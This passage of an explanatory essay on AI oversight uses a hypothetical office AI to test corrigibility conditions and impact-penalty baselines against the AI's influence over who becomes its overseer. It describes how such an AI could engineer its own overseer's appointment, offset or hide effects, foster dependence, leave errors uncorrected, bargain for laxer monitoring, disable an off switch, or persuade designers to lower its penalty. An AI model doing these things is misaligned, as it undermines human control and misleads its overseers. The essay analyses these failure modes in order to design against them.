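| Help both equally | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Favour Ana's project | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Work on Ben's project | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The AI would obey any stop order, and shutting it down would do no harm. Favouring Ana still makes the AI's expected value negative, because she is unlikely to give a stop order when one is needed.

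Carey and Everitt require the AI's policy to ensure that a particular human is vigilant, rather than assuming it. Their own algorithm maximises reward subject to all three conditions. In the office example, an AI that must ensure a vigilant head therefore has a reason to select its own overseer by getting Ben appointed, even though the rule is meant to keep the AI under control. Even if the designers required only a 70% chance of a vigilant head, working on Ben's project would be the only option that qualified.

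One possible repair is to require vigilance separately under each candidate:

P(the head is vigilant | do(A = a)) = 1, for a = Ana and for a = Ben.

The AI can no longer meet the condition by changing who wins. It has to help whoever is in post notice problems, for example by putting a fault at the top of a report instead of leaving it in a log. If Ana would ignore the report too, no policy meets the condition, and it is up to the board whether to change the head or the AI. The designers would also have to reward clear reporting, because causal indifference gives an agent no incentive to inform the human properly.

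Even a vigilant head gives only limited protection against influence. Carey and Everitt imagine an AI that cures cancer while manipulating a human into giving it more computing power. The human need not request shutdown, because the AI does more good than harm. Likewise, the head might keep a very useful AI running while the AI influenced the choice of her successor.

### Who holds the off switch?

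Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes replacing an AI's single reward with five values in strict order of priority:

1. Deference: wait for human approval before acting.
2. Switch access: leave the off switch as usable as it was.
3. Truthfulness: say only true things.
4. Low impact: avoid changing how far a range of other goals could be met.
5. Task reward: do the job well.

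The AI maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on the first four.

The second value doesn't stop the AI from influencing who holds the switch. It depends on the variable "ButtonFunctional", which is 1 if the AI shuts down when it waits and the human replies "off". The variable does not record who that human is, or whether she would ever give that reply. In the office, the switch works equally well after all three actions, so the AI gets no penalty for favouring Ana. Deference doesn't protect the appointment either. It lets the present head veto the AI's work on a project, but the board chooses his successor.

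The low-impact value could cover appointments, because designers choose which goals it monitors. In a version published in 2026, Nayebi gives two examples. One is whether anyone *could* press the off switch within a set number of steps, which Ana could do as easily as Ben. The other is whether the AI's values stay the same, which also discourages it from getting humans to change them. A designer could add the identity of the head. But the AI's impact is measured one step at a time, and the head will still be the same the day after the AI helps Ana, so the designer would have to monitor Ana's *chance* of being appointed instead.

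With strict priorities, the AI would then put avoiding any shift in that chance ahead of its whole task. If equal help counted as doing nothing, the AI would always help equally, however urgent Ben's project became. The 2025 version would also count a head's ordinary retirement as the AI's impact, because it assumes that the world stays exactly as it is when the AI does nothing. The 2026 version corrects this by letting the rest of the world change in the comparison.

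Nayebi also models gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Each action raises it by an amount the designers set, and a corrigible AI may not raise it more than doing nothing would. Designers could assign a positive amount to favouring a candidate for overseer, but only if they already knew which work would affect the contest.

Nayebi's proof that the AI benefits humans uses Carey and Everitt's theorem, and assumes caution and a vigilant human. The human in the model follows one fixed policy. That policy could in principle include a change of head, but then every head who might take over would have to be vigilant, and Ana is not. Nayebi separately proves that a corrigible AI need not be beneficial. An office AI that asks permission, keeps its switch working and tells the truth could still have an expected value of −0.2 if its work made Ana's appointment likely enough.

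## Choosing a baseline when useful work affects careers

Suppose that without the AI, Ana would have a 0.7 chance of becoming head of the office. She has an experienced team, while Ben works mostly alone and gains more from each hour of help. If the AI helps both projects equally, her chance drops to 0.5, as in the earlier calculations. If it now refuses to work on either, her chance rises to 0.8, higher than it would have been without the AI, because Ben's project has come to depend on it. Every option, including refusal, therefore puts one of them at a disadvantage.

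Designers therefore need something to compare the AI with before they can say how much influence it has had. Most of the calculations so far have used equal help, without much justification. At least five other baselines are plausible, and they give very different answers in the office. (The chances below are invented, like the other numbers in the example.)

| Baseline | Ana's chance under it | The AI's closest option |
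|---|---|---|
| No AI since deployment | 0.7 | Equal help or favouring Ana |
| Inaction from now on | 0.8 | Favouring Ana |
| Equal help | 0.5 | Equal help |
| The previous system or human staff | 0.6 | Equal help |
| The present head frozen in post | 0 | None, since he is leaving anyway |
| The result the appointment rules would give on accurate information | 0.3 | Ben's project |

The 0.3 in the last row assumes that Ana inherited a project that was already going well, which the board tends to overlook.

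### Two uses for a baseline

Designers can penalise the AI for moving Ana's chance away from the baseline, or insert the baseline into a path-specific objective. The table shows both methods with the no-AI baseline of 0.7, where λ is the weight of the penalty. Inserting the baseline gives a later reward of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.

| Action | Distance from 0.7 | Ordinary objective with penalty | Path-specific objective with penalty |
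|---|---|---|---|
| Help both equally | 0.2 | 13 − 0.2λ | 14.2 − 0.2λ |
| Favour Ana's project | 0.2 | 14.4 − 0.2λ | 13.2 − 0.2λ |
| Work on Ben's project | 0.5 | 12.2 − 0.5λ | 15.2 − 0.5λ |

Equal help lowers Ana's chance by 0.2 and favouring her raises it by 0.2, so the penalty is the same for both. Under the ordinary objective, favouring Ana stays 1.4 points ahead of equal help at every weight. With a baseline of 0.5, any weight above 3.5 was enough to prevent this. For a baseline b between 0.5 and 0.7, the weight has to exceed

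1.4 / (1.4 − 2b),

which is 7 at b = 0.6 and 14 at b = 0.65. If a designer had settled on a weight of 4 and then revised the baseline from 0.5 to 0.6, the AI would go back to favouring Ana.

The path-specific objective is less sensitive to the baseline because the AI gains nothing from influencing the result. With a baseline of 0.7, favouring Ana always scores 1 point less than equal help, and equal help beats Ben's project at any weight above 3.33. That threshold is the same with a baseline of 0.5, because Ben's project is 0.3 further than equal help from both baselines. But a baseline above 0.7 can still lead the AI to favour Ana, even though that is the least valuable work. At 0.75, favouring Ana is the closest option to the baseline, and the AI chooses it at any weight above 10.

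Without a penalty, the baseline often makes no difference to a path-specific objective. If R(x, Ana) and R(x, Ben) are the later rewards under each head after action x, the score is

T(x) + b · R(x, Ana) + (1 − b) · R(x, Ben).

Raising b from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.2 times the gap between the two rewards to each action's score. In the original example, the gap is 6 for every action, so every score rises by 1.2 and the AI's choice stays the same.

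The choice can change when the value of the work depends on who becomes head. Suppose the AI also has time to build one of two tools. One is worth 4, but only if Ana becomes head, and the other is worth 5, but only if Ben does.

| Tool | Score with a baseline of 0.5 | Score with a baseline of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| For Ana | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| For Ben | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The AI builds Ben's tool if the baseline is below 5/9 (about 0.56) and Ana's if it is above. This could influence the appointment too, since a board may prefer the candidate whose plans the office is already equipped for. The designers' choice of baseline would then have helped that candidate, even though the AI had no motive to do so.

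### If nobody had switched the AI on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the actual world with one in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. They imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the "off" world has a definite probability. One of their penalties is

R = max |P(v | on) − P(v | off)|,

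where v is a combination of values for a very long list of ordinary facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. An office could add the name of its next head to the list.

Under this baseline, the AI may do anything that leaves the contest as it would have been without an AI. It may not shift the contest, even in ways that seem fair, such as giving Ben the kind of support Ana already gets from her team.

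It is hard to say what the "off" world contains. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal failed, people would probably try again. The office would likewise have bought another AI, which might have helped Ben just as much. The "off" world also differs more from the actual one every year. If Ben took his job because the office had an AI, he wouldn't be a candidate in the world without one.

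An AI can satisfy this baseline by offsetting its own effects, like the agent that puts the rescued vase back on the belt. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of low-impact methods, points out that such an agent would reverse its actions without considering the harm this causes. If the office AI helped Ben and then withdrew, he might be worse off than if he had never planned around its help.

Some offsetting is desirable, though. If the AI accidentally deletes Ben's files while working for Ana, it should restore them. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* suggests using a causal graph to separate the effects of completing the task, which the agent should leave in place, from the agent's other effects, which it may undo. If the task was to rescue Ana's project, the AI would restore Ben's files but leave Ana's improved reputation in place. This rule protects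 the value of the work, but it also means accepting the work's effect on the appointment.

### Inaction from now on

At every step, designers can ask what would happen if the AI did nothing from then on, and use the answer as the baseline. This spares them from having to imagine a very different world without the AI. It also removes the incentive to offset earlier effects, because the AI is penalized for each effect once, when it acts, and gains nothing by reversing it later.

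The drawback is that each new baseline includes everything the AI has already done. Suppose Ana's chance starts at 0.5 and the AI gives her a little extra help each month, which raises it by 0.1.

| Month | Ana's chance if the AI stops now | Her chance after this month's help | Distance from the renewed baseline | Distance from the original 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
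| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the penalty counts every shift in full, the four penalties add up to the same 0.4. But designers will probably want to ignore small shifts, since nearly everything the AI does affects somebody's career a little. If they ignore shifts below 0.15, the AI can take Ana from 0.5 to 0.9 without a penalty. With the original baseline, it would exceed the limit in the second month.

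The result is even worse if designers compare only the present state of the world. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact just after the action, and by the time it falls off and breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Designers usually fix this by forecasting what would follow from each action if the agent then did nothing.

Even with forecasts, an agent may have no reason to repair damage. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

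An office AI could even lose points for correcting a mistake. Suppose it sends the board an inaccurate report that will raise Ana's chance from 0.5 to 0.7, and it is penalized for the shift of 0.2. The next day the baseline is 0.7, so correcting the report counts as another shift of 0.2 and brings a second penalty. An AI that avoids the penalty would leave the error in place.

A path-specific objective can also start each decision from the current state of the world, which makes past influence part of the baseline. This is less dangerous than doing the same with a renewed penalty, because the path-specific objective gave the AI no motive to build up that influence. A renewed penalty can leave an AI with a stake in the result and an opportunity to affect it in small steps.

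Using inaction as the baseline also causes problems. A car whose driving system does nothing will probably crash, so *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* treats finding a safe baseline for continuous tasks as an open problem. Krakovna and her co-authors add that if a crash is the default, a self-driving agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if Ben's project would collapse without the AI, the AI could do careless work on it and still leave him better off than the baseline.

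An AI can exploit this by making people dependent on it. The more Ben's project would suffer if the AI stopped, the less the AI has to help him to be above the baseline. Designers could use an orderly handover to human staff as the baseline instead of a sudden stop, but the comparison would be realistic only if they planned and funded that handover.

### Equal help

Equal help is easy to explain and check. The AI may do any amount of work for the candidates as long as it helps them equally. It cannot give more help to the more urgent project, so the office loses 1 point of task value in the original example.

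However, "equal" can mean several things, including equal time and equal improvement. Suppose an hour of the AI's time adds 1 point to Ana's project result and 2 points to Ben's. If each gets 15 hours, the results rise by 15 and 30 points. To raise both by 20 points, the AI would have to give Ana 20 hours and Ben 10. Either split is equal help by one measure and favouritism by the other, and the two splits would probably give Ana different chances.

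An AI with a stake in the result could choose whichever measure suits its favourite. Even with a fixed measure, it could give Ana her hours just before the board meets, or spend Ben's on work that nobody will notice. Designers who choose this baseline should fix the measure in advance and also check the timing and quality of the work.

Equal help for Ana and Ben can also be unfair to a candidate from another organisation. She gets no help from the office AI, so her chance falls as Ana's and Ben's projects improve. The AI could help her only by working for a rival organisation, which the office is unlikely to allow. The board would have to account for this difference in help when it compares the candidates.

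### The previous system or human staff

The designers could instead ask how Ana and Ben would have fared with the staff or software that did the job before. Records of this baseline usually exist, and people in the office already accept that the old staff affected careers. The AI would then be allowed to give more help to an urgent project if its predecessors did, but not to shift the contest further than they would have.

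But old habits can be unfair. If the human staff preferred to work for senior people, the baseline includes that preference, and the AI would be penalised for being more even-handed. The AI may also do far more work than the staff did. Two hours a week of staff time on a favourite's project may have made little difference, but an AI that copied the staff's priorities while doing fifty times as much work could decide the contest. Designers therefore need to compare the effect on Ana's chance of winning as well as the division of time.

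Replacing the AI with newer versions can reset the baseline too. Suppose the human staff would have given Ana a chance of 0.6, and each new version may shift it by 0.05 from the previous version's level. After six versions her chance could be 0.9, although every version passed the test. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly warn that many AIs at once could have a large combined impact even if each has little impact on its own. An office that uses several AI systems would therefore need a limit on their total influence, measured from a baseline that doesn't move with each upgrade.

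### Keeping the present overseers

The simplest baseline to state is that the present overseers keep their posts, because their names are on record. It suits a short task that will end before any appointment is due. On a longer task, penalizing departures from this baseline penalizes succession itself and gives the AI a reason to protect incumbents, as in the earlier example of an unpopular head. *Low impact agency* rejects the starting state as a baseline because the resulting stagnation would be undesirable.

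In this example, the head will leave regardless of what the AI does. Every action therefore gets the same penalty, so an AI with the ordinary objective favours Ana however heavily the penalty is weighted. If a path-specific objective is calculated as though the head stayed, both new tools count as worthless because neither Ana nor Ben ever takes charge, and the AI would spend its time on tools for somebody who has left.

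Someone could also exploit the choice of date. If the baseline is whoever held the office at deployment, a group that gains control of the office could redeploy the AI the next day, and the AI would then protect the group's position. The same would happen if the AI could trigger its own redeployment after a favourable appointment.

A poor baseline can be worse than no penalty. Krakovna and her co-authors scored agents from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired one. In their sushi restaurant task, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the customer's food alone. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three kinds of penalty lowered the score to 0. In the conveyor belt task, where the agent should save a vase, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Under several penalties that used inaction since the start as the baseline, agents scored 0 because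 they put the vase back on the belt.

The baseline can also affect whether an agent accepts shutdown. In another of their tests, the agent could disable an off switch that would stop it before it reached its goal. No version disabled the switch when the baseline was the starting state. When the baseline was inaction, agents penalized only for losing options disabled it, but those penalized for any change in their options did not. The designers of an office AI should therefore retest its response to stop orders whenever they change the baseline, even if the change seems to concern only appointments.

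#### Clingy agents

Some researchers call an agent "clingy" if it interferes with what other people do, like the agent that takes the customer's sushi. An office AI would be clingy if it tried to prevent a resignation that had nothing to do with it.

Comparing the world with and without the agent removes part of the problem, because a resignation that would have happened anyway appears in both. But the comparison doesn't settle how to treat people's reactions to the agent. If the agent is penalized for everything people do in response to its work, it can gain by controlling them, but if it is penalized for none of their reactions, it can get them to do things it would have been penalized for doing itself.

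This dilemma is hard to avoid with appointments, because the AI can affect the result only through the board's decision. Exempting human reactions from the penalty would therefore exempt all of the AI's influence. Penalizing the AI for them makes it partly responsible for a choice that belongs to the board, and gives it a reason to steer the board back towards the baseline. The AI might instead avoid influencing the board, since controlling people is itself a large change, but the penalty doesn't guarantee this.

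A formula also seems unlikely to settle which reactions the AI should answer for. Threatening a board member and finishing a report on time can both change a vote, but they differ in whether the influence is acceptable. Deciding that requires judging particular routes of influence, as the board has to do for its own decisions.

### What the rules would give on accurate information

Another possible baseline is the appointment the board would make if it followed its own rules and knew the relevant facts. The AI may then correct a false claim about either candidate, because that brings the actual appointment closer to the baseline. The AI must not mislead the board or hide how much of a project it did itself.

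This baseline comes closest to what people want from an appointment, but it is the hardest to define. The AI's work changes the facts themselves, so the designers have to decide whether the board in the baseline knows only how each project went, or also how it would have gone with less help. They also have to decide how the board would weigh those facts, which its written rules may not cover.

The larger danger is that the AI supplies the estimate. Suppose it concludes that a well-informed board would give Ana a 0.3 chance of appointment. If the penalty is on distance from 0.3, Ben's project is the closest option, and under the ordinary objective the AI chooses it whenever the penalty's weight is above 8. The penalty would then make the AI steer the appointment towards its own opinion of the candidates, even if that opinion reflects a flaw in its training.

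A path-specific objective with 0.3 inserted gives the AI no reason to cause that result, but an error in the number could still lead it to build the wrong tool. For planning useful work, though, a forecast of what the real board will do is better than an ideal, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the action the AI is about to choose. The accurate-information baseline seems most useful for a later audit, in which people who don't rely on the AI check whether the board had the facts it needed.

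### Harm depends on the default

Philosophers and computer scientists face the same choice when they define harm. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. If U is the person's utility after the action and U′ is what it would have been after a default action, the harm is the expected value of

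max(0, U′ − U),

given what actually happened.

They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, so average results alone don't distinguish them. But if the default is no treatment, the first harms nobody, while the second harms 10% of all patients, who would have recovered untreated but die instead.

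The same calculation can show who loses from the AI's work. Let the post be worth 1 to each candidate, and assume as before that the other influences on the board, L, stay the same when the AI's action changes.

| Default | Harm from equal help | Harm from favouring Ana | Harm from working on Ben's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Ana, 0.2 | Ben, 0.2 | Ana, 0.5 |
| Equal help | None | Ben, 0.4 | Ana, 0.3 |
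| The urgent project first, which is Ben's | Ben, 0.3 | Ben, 0.7 | None |

If the AI helps Ana and Ben equally, the choice of default determines whether that counts as harming Ana, Ben or nobody. Counting only losses doesn't solve the problem either, because whatever one candidate loses, the other gains. Ana can't become head without Ben losing the post, whereas a patient can recover without making another patient ill.

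Richens and his co-authors treat the default as part of the question, much as a drug trial has to specify what the control group receives. In their example, Alice doesn't harm Bob by failing to give him golf clubs, but she does harm him if she works in a golf shop and withholds clubs he has already paid for. If the office has promised its managers support, the office AI is more like Alice in the shop. Ben could then complain if the AI refused to help him, although he had no claim to that help before the promise.

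#### A default action or a default utility?

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to using a default action, because by definition the default can never harm anyone. They imagine a doctor who prescribes the right medicine and causes a rare allergic reaction that is much worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor has done no harm, which seems wrong. The table likewise shows "None" wherever the AI's action is also the default.

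"A Causal Analysis of Harm" defines harm relative to a default utility. An action harms a person if it causes an outcome worth less to her than this default, and another action would have caused a better one. The default can vary with local expectations. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

The appendix to *Counterfactual harm* responds to the medical example by choosing a different default. It argues that the question is whether the medicine itself was harmful, so the right comparison is with no treatment, whatever the guidelines required. Both sides reach the same conclusion about the patient. They disagree about which part of the analysis requires judgement, and neither has a general rule for making that judgement.

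A default utility helps with appointments because it separates what candidates want from what they can reasonably expect. Neither Ana nor Ben is entitled to the post, but both may be entitled to a fair contest. If that means a 0.5 chance of appointment, equal help doesn't harm Ana, although she would have had a 0.7 chance without the AI. If her team's strength is a good reason to appoint her, she might be entitled to the 0.7 chance. Causal analysis can't determine which chance she is entitled to, so the board has to decide.

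#### Influence that would have happened anyway

Comparisons with a default can also miss influence that pre-empts someone else's. If a thief steals Bob's golf clubs just before another thief would have taken them, the first thief has harmed Bob even though he would have lost the clubs anyway. Similarly, an office AI might ruin Ben's project with a misleading report shortly before a rival's system would have done the same. Compared with a world without the AI, the report has no effect on the appointment.

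Richens and his co-authors deal with such cases by leaving out the path through the other thief's behaviour. Beckers and his co-authors hold fixed the fact that the other thief took nothing, then ask what would have happened without the robbery. Both methods identify the AI's report as harmful. The two groups disagree about how much freedom this leaves the modeller. Beckers's group worries that someone who can choose which paths to count can tailor the answer, and wants a more principled way of choosing. In the office, a published list of acceptable routes would limit that freedom.

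The choice of alternatives also matters. Beckers and his co-authors describe a self-driving car that hits a safety fence to avoid a worse collision, injuring its driver. If those were its only options, the manufacturer can argue that the car chose the less harmful one. The driver replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. An office AI may similarly seem to have only three options, each of which leaves someone worse off. It could also tell the board that its work is about to affect the contest and ask how to divide its time. The division will still affect Ana and Ben, but the board will have chosen it.

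### Offers, threats and the normal course of events

The baseline also determines whether an AI that attaches conditions to its help is making an offer or a threat. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion* distinguishes the two by whether a proposal makes the consequences of someone's choice better or worse than they would be in the normal and expected course of events. "Expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires, and these can differ. His example is a slave-owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with the usual day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave.

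Suppose the previous staff always neglected Ben's project, and the AI offers to help him if he promises to monitor it less strictly as head. Compared with what the staff used to do, the offer gives Ben an extra option. But if the office owes him ordinary support, the AI is threatening to withhold it. The AI can influence a future overseer this way without helping to choose him, and a baseline that describes only past practice would not reveal the threat.

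The baselines of no AI, inaction from now on, and the previous staff describe a normal course of events, while the result that accurate information would produce describes what ought to happen. Equal help can describe either one, depending on whether the office has promised it.

Nozick tentatively suggested that when the two courses diverge, the relevant one is whichever the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat. This works less well with two rivals for one post. Ana prefers the baseline of 0.8, Ben prefers 0.3, and neither has a better claim to choose. The authority to choose has to come from the process that makes the appointment. The board could publish a rule before the contest starts, for example that the AI will work on the most urgent project and the board will correct the results for the AI's help. The candidates would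 then know what to expect, and the AI could not choose a baseline afterwards to justify what it had done.

### Estimating appointments that did not happen

Once the board has chosen a baseline, someone still has to estimate Ana's chance under it, usually from very few contests. Suppose a candidate in Ana's position won seven of the last ten. The best estimate is 0.7, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, which includes the point at which the AI switches from Ben's tool to Ana's. To tell a true chance of 0.7 from 0.5 at a 5% significance level with 80% power, the office would need about 47 contests. At one contest every four years, that would take nearly two centuries, and the board, the candidates and the work would all change in that time.

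Small changes can also decide who wins. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He eats apricots instead of biscuits, which changes his vote and the winner. They argue that this should not count as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it and many other minor events could have had the same effect. They would therefore compare each candidate's chances of winning, as judged beforehand, and ignore who actually won.

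*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives a reason to look at individual cases. Suppose a person who walks into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. An agent should not interfere when the person is about to knock it over, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. An agent that only kept the average at 10% could interfere in some cases and break the vase in others. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what would have happened in each, and the paper says it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. For appointments, the shared factor L stands for that knowledge, which no record contains.

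Designers probably have to judge ordinary work by how it changes each candidate's chances of appointment, and examine individual cases when something looks wrong. An AI that happened to delay an email to the board member with the deciding vote has done nothing suspicious. But if the AI knew how the vote stood and chose which email to delay, its influence was predictable, even if its average effect over many contests is close to zero.

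Mock boards can supply more data, but their members know that their choice has no effect, and they may lack the private information that decides real contests. Designers are safer trying the whole range of plausible baselines than relying on a single number. With baselines between 0.40 and 0.89, Ana's tool could score as little as 1.6 and Ben's as little as 0.55. A simpler tool worth 2 under either head would score 2 across the range. Choosing it gives up some value if the estimate is good, but the AI doesn't have to bet on which candidate will win.

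The estimate should come from people outside the contest, before the AI begins work, and the AI should have no means of revising it. Armstrong and Levinstein have the AI calculate its penalty from its own probabilities, and they worry about what would happen if it modified the part of itself that does this. An office AI could also lower its penalty without changing its work, by persuading the designers that Ana had always been likely to win.
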